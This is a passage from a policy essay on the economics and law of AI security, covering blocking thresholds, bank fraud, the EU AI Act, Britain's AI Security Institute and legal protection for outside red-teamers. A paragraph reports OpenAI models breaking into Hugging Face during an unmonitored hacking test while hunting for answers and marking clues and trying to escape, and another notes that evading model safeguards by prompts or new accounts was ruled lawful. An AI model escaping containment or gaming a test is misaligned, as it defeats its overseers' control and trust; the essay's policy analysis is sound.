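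### When it pays to block someone

Suppose a check estimates that a person has a probability p of being an attacker. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a successful attack. By the same reasoning as for a chatbot's refusals, blocking the person costs less on average when pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when

p > c/(c + L)

If c is 50 and L is 100, the check should block anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above 33%. But a deployer may count only the costs it pays itself. An agency that wrongly rejects a benefits claimant might spend a little on handling the complaint, while the claimant goes without the money. The threshold then changes as follows:

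| Share of c the deployer bears | Share of L the deployer bears | Threshold for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 33% |
| A tenth | All | 4.8% |
| All | A tenth | 83% |
| A tenth | A tenth | 33% |

A deployer that bears only a tenth of the harm from blocking innocent people will block people who have a 10% chance of being attackers. Suppose each attacker let through causes a loss of 100, and blocking an innocent person does 50 of harm. Among 1,000 people with that 10% chance, 100 are attackers and 900 are innocent, so blocking them all prevents losses of 10,000 and does 45,000 of harm. The deployer bears 4,500 of that harm and comes out 5,500 ahead, while the innocent people bear the other 40,500.

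When the deployer bears a tenth of both costs, the threshold is right again. But the deployer also gets only a tenth of the benefit of a more accurate check, so it has little reason to pay for one.

A law could make the deployer pay 45 to each person it wrongly blocks, so that it bears the full cost of 50. This works only if people claim, and many would never learn that a security system had rejected them, or why. If one in ten claimed, the deployer's expected cost per false alarm would be 9.5 and the threshold would rise only to 8.7%.

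A single threshold also can't suit everyone. For a claimant who would lose their home without the payment, c might be 400, which puts the threshold at 80%. And the formula assumes p is accurate. If a detector overestimates p for people with a rare accent, it will block too many of them even when the deployer bears every cost.

### Cash machines and the price of carelessness

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity results from perverse incentives at least as much as from weak technology. He had earlier advised bank customers in a legal dispute over cash-machine fraud. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer to bear the loss.

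This should have saved the British banks money. But they spent more on security and suffered more fraud, according to a passage by Anderson and the security economist Tyler Moore in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). Anderson and Moore suggest, as a possible explanation, that staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Banks in the two countries also differed in other ways.

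The British banks roughly fit the table's last row, since they bore little of the loss from fraud or the harm from wrongly accusing a customer. In one English case, police charged a woman over a colleague's missing money, even though staff at the company used the cash machine for one another and the colleague's PIN was well known.

Moore and Anderson (2011) argue in *Economics and Internet Security* that systems often fail because the organisations defending them don't bear the full costs of failure. With learned systems, it can be hard to tell who would bear those costs. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an introduction to US law for researchers, describes a hypothetical drone maker that takes a model from academics, converts it to run with different software and hosts it on a commercial cloud. If an adversarial example makes the drone injure someone, a court would struggle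 to say whose component had failed, and it would have no accepted standard for telling negligent development from responsible development. Until a court or legislature settles the matter, the injured person may have to bear the loss alone.

### Where the attackers go next

A defence can also move costs onto people who have never dealt with the deployer. When European banks introduced payment cards with chips, losses did not fall as predicted. Some kinds of fraud declined but others grew rapidly, a change Anderson described as diverting fraud rather than stopping it.

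Suppose a large bank's new identity check stops 100 frauds a month there, but the fraudsters commit 60 of them at a smaller bank instead. The large bank records 100 frauds prevented, although the total across both banks falls by only 40 and the smaller bank's customers suffer 60 more.

Hardening some targets can also protect the rest. TaoSecurity's excerpts describe Ayres and Levitt's 1997 study of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply because the trade in stolen cars had become too dangerous. Thieves couldn't see which cars had the device, so owners without it benefited too.

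An identity check is probably more like the chip card, because fraudsters can find out which organisations have a good one by trying a few times. Fixes to widely used software, such as those from Project Glasswing, leave attackers fewer weak targets to move to. Neither the chip card nor Lojack involved a learned system, though, so they can only suggest what would happen with one.

### Leaving it to deployers

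Deployers know their products, see attacks first, and can change a setting the same day. No legislator could sensibly have told Apple how many failed matches should make an iPhone ask for a passcode. Leaving that choice to Apple works well enough because customers who get false alarms can turn the feature off or buy another phone. Leaving the choice to the deployer works much less well for benefits claimants and marchers, who can't switch to another system.

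A deployer can also use the law to extend its threat model. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or damaging it. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that some courts had treated a breach of a service's terms as exceeding authorised access, so the company that wrote the terms helped define the crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which made a breach of terms a weaker basis for prosecution, but the company can still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

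The same paper suggests that prosecutors might treat stickers on a stop sign as "code" that damages a car's computer. A court that accepted this might be asked to apply it to a protester whose printed glasses mislead a police camera, although the paper defends such glasses as a way for dissidents to avoid detection. The law is no clearer on poisoning, since it gives little guidance on when an innocuous input becomes malicious. The volunteers in Kulynych and colleagues' example, who shift a bank's model by taking out real loans and repaying them, would be a hard case.

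Suppliers sometimes try to set terms for the deployer. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the US Defense Department should not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had in effect treated its customer as a possible attacker, much as the remedies that Albert and colleagues take from spyware policy would require.

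Hegseth's position has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. But the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) points out that lawful uses may still lack adequate protection for civil liberties. It adds that a company's red lines have little effect without technical and contractual ways to enforce them.

### Duties in the EU's AI Act

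A legislature can make all competing deployers consider people they would otherwise ignore. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to do this for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing applicants for credit or public benefits.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, with measures where appropriate against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies providing public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system. They must identify which groups it is likely to affect, how it might harm them, and what the deployer will do if it does, including how people can complain.

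Together, the two articles cover more of Baldwin's questions about security than the formal threat models do. But the deployer writes the rights assessment, and the Act encourages but does not require the deployer to involve the people affected, whereas participatory threat modelling starts with them. Article 15 also describes the attacker as an unauthorised third party, which excludes a police force that misuses its own cameras but could include a marcher who tries to fool them.

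The list of high-risk uses omits some of the security systems most likely to turn innocent people away. The credit scoring entry exempts software for detecting financial fraud, and the biometrics entry exempts checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. An agency may therefore never have to assess the risk that a liveness check will mistake a benefits claimant for someone in a mask, unless the check is part of a system that decides who is eligible.

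None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies have a fair argument for the delay, since they need technical standards that define an appropriate level of robustness, but it leaves the people subject to these systems without the protection until then.

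### What Britain's institute stopped covering

Governments can employ specialists and see secret intelligence, so they are better placed than anyone else to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They can also change what counts as AI safety. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent.

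In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle's letter to a parliamentary committee, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said others were addressing. Ian Hogarth, its chair, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported.

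A small institute can reasonably concentrate on what few other bodies can do, and fraud and child abuse affect ordinary people's lives. Critics still objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities make such uses dangerous.

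The new division of work also separates problems that belong together. A fraud detector that keeps accusing people with darker skin is a security system with a bias problem. If the institute studies how criminals get past such a detector and another body studies discrimination, both can easily overlook what happens to honest people when someone tightens the settings to stop criminals.

In the United States, much of the threat model is secret. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary government testing of leading models' cyber capabilities through a classified process. Agencies also help choose "trusted partners" who receive models early, a counterpart to the companies' own verified-access programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* calls for independent assessment and published criteria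 for choosing partners. Secrecy may keep a test's contents from attackers, but there seems to be less reason to keep a hospital from knowing what it must do to qualify as a partner.

### Dangerous uses before release

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, responded to the June order by asking Congress to set testing standards and establish who is accountable. In October, Toh (2026), one of the center's lawyers, went further in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, arguing that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

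*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) supports Toh's argument with an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Filters and identity checks protect third parties from a model's users, but no user had access to these models yet. The models were searching for answers to a hacking test and for clues to how it would be marked. OpenAI's researchers left them unmonitored, with enough time and computing power to keep trying to escape. Better containment was available and might have held them, although MacCarthy and Beier doubt that any containment would always hold a sufficiently capable model.

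Companies might not fix this alone, because each fears that slowing down would give a rival a decisive lead. A rule that applied to every company would ease that pressure. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research, so that safety would no longer depend on each company's judgement.

Support for examining models used behind closed doors crosses party lines. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, calls undisclosed models a loophole because companies' own staff use the strongest systems while the government's testing misses them. Its concern is what the government can test and access, which differs from protecting Hugging Face. Toh's phrase could also describe a government using a model in secret.

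Inspection would be difficult because outsiders can't report a private experiment they don't know about. A strict rule might also discourage useful tests. A developer needs to know how well its models can hack before deciding who should have them. Requiring isolation, monitoring and prompt reports of failures would interfere less with that work than banning dangerous tests, but inspectors would still need access to the laboratory.

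### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside testers can look for harms that a deployer has no reason to find and a government has dropped from its remit. But they often have to attack a model to show how it fails. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined seven AI companies and found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could plagiarise. The artist is a co-author of the paper, and much of the evidence comes from the team's own experience and that of colleagues. They note that this evidence leaves out researchers who were too worried to begin.

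Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or penalise their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Both would cover testing for any model behaviour the company's rules prohibit, including hateful or discriminatory output, as well as for conventional security flaws. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone.

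Under this proposal, protection would depend on what testers did, and the company would not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Universities and non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, so access would depend less on knowing someone at the company. A criminal posing as a researcher would lose the protection by breaking the rules, though perhaps only after doing damage. The company's promises could not protect anyone from prosecution. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some research on model safety.

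US law currently treats someone looking for a security flaw better than someone looking for discrimination. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security research. But section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted work, and in 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a petition to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including bias, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, thought the platforms' control over access was causing the problem, not section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

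That reasoning did help testers in one respect, because the office said that using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban and evading limits on the number of queries do not in themselves violate section 1201. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably still violates it. A tester who breaks encryption to find out whether a model discriminates could be liable, while one looking for a security flaw would be exempt. The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for the three years from October 2027, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

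An auditor who reconstructs a lender's model to test it for bias is in a somewhat better position under copyright law. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* explains that copyright protects how code is written, not what it does, so a reconstructed model probably would not infringe. The lender might still sue for breach of its terms, or for disclosure of a trade secret if it took reasonable care to keep the model private.

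Britain is considering changes to its Computer Misuse Act. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that researchers had hoped for a legal defence for good-faith security work, but that the planned reform was "much narrower". Campaigners want a public-interest defence, which one supporter quoted in Computer Weekly called the minimum that defenders need. Protection limited to security work would leave out many people who test for discrimination, as in American law.

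Companies can act without waiting for legislation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects companies with people who find flaws in their systems, launched a shared set of terms authorising good-faith AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). But a company with something to hide can decline to adopt the terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* calls a safe harbour a top priority for policymakers, and this is a good reason to make it one. Even with legal protection, a tester who shows that a liveness check rejects one group ten times as often as another can only publish the result, and a deployer, a regulator or a court must still get the check fixed.
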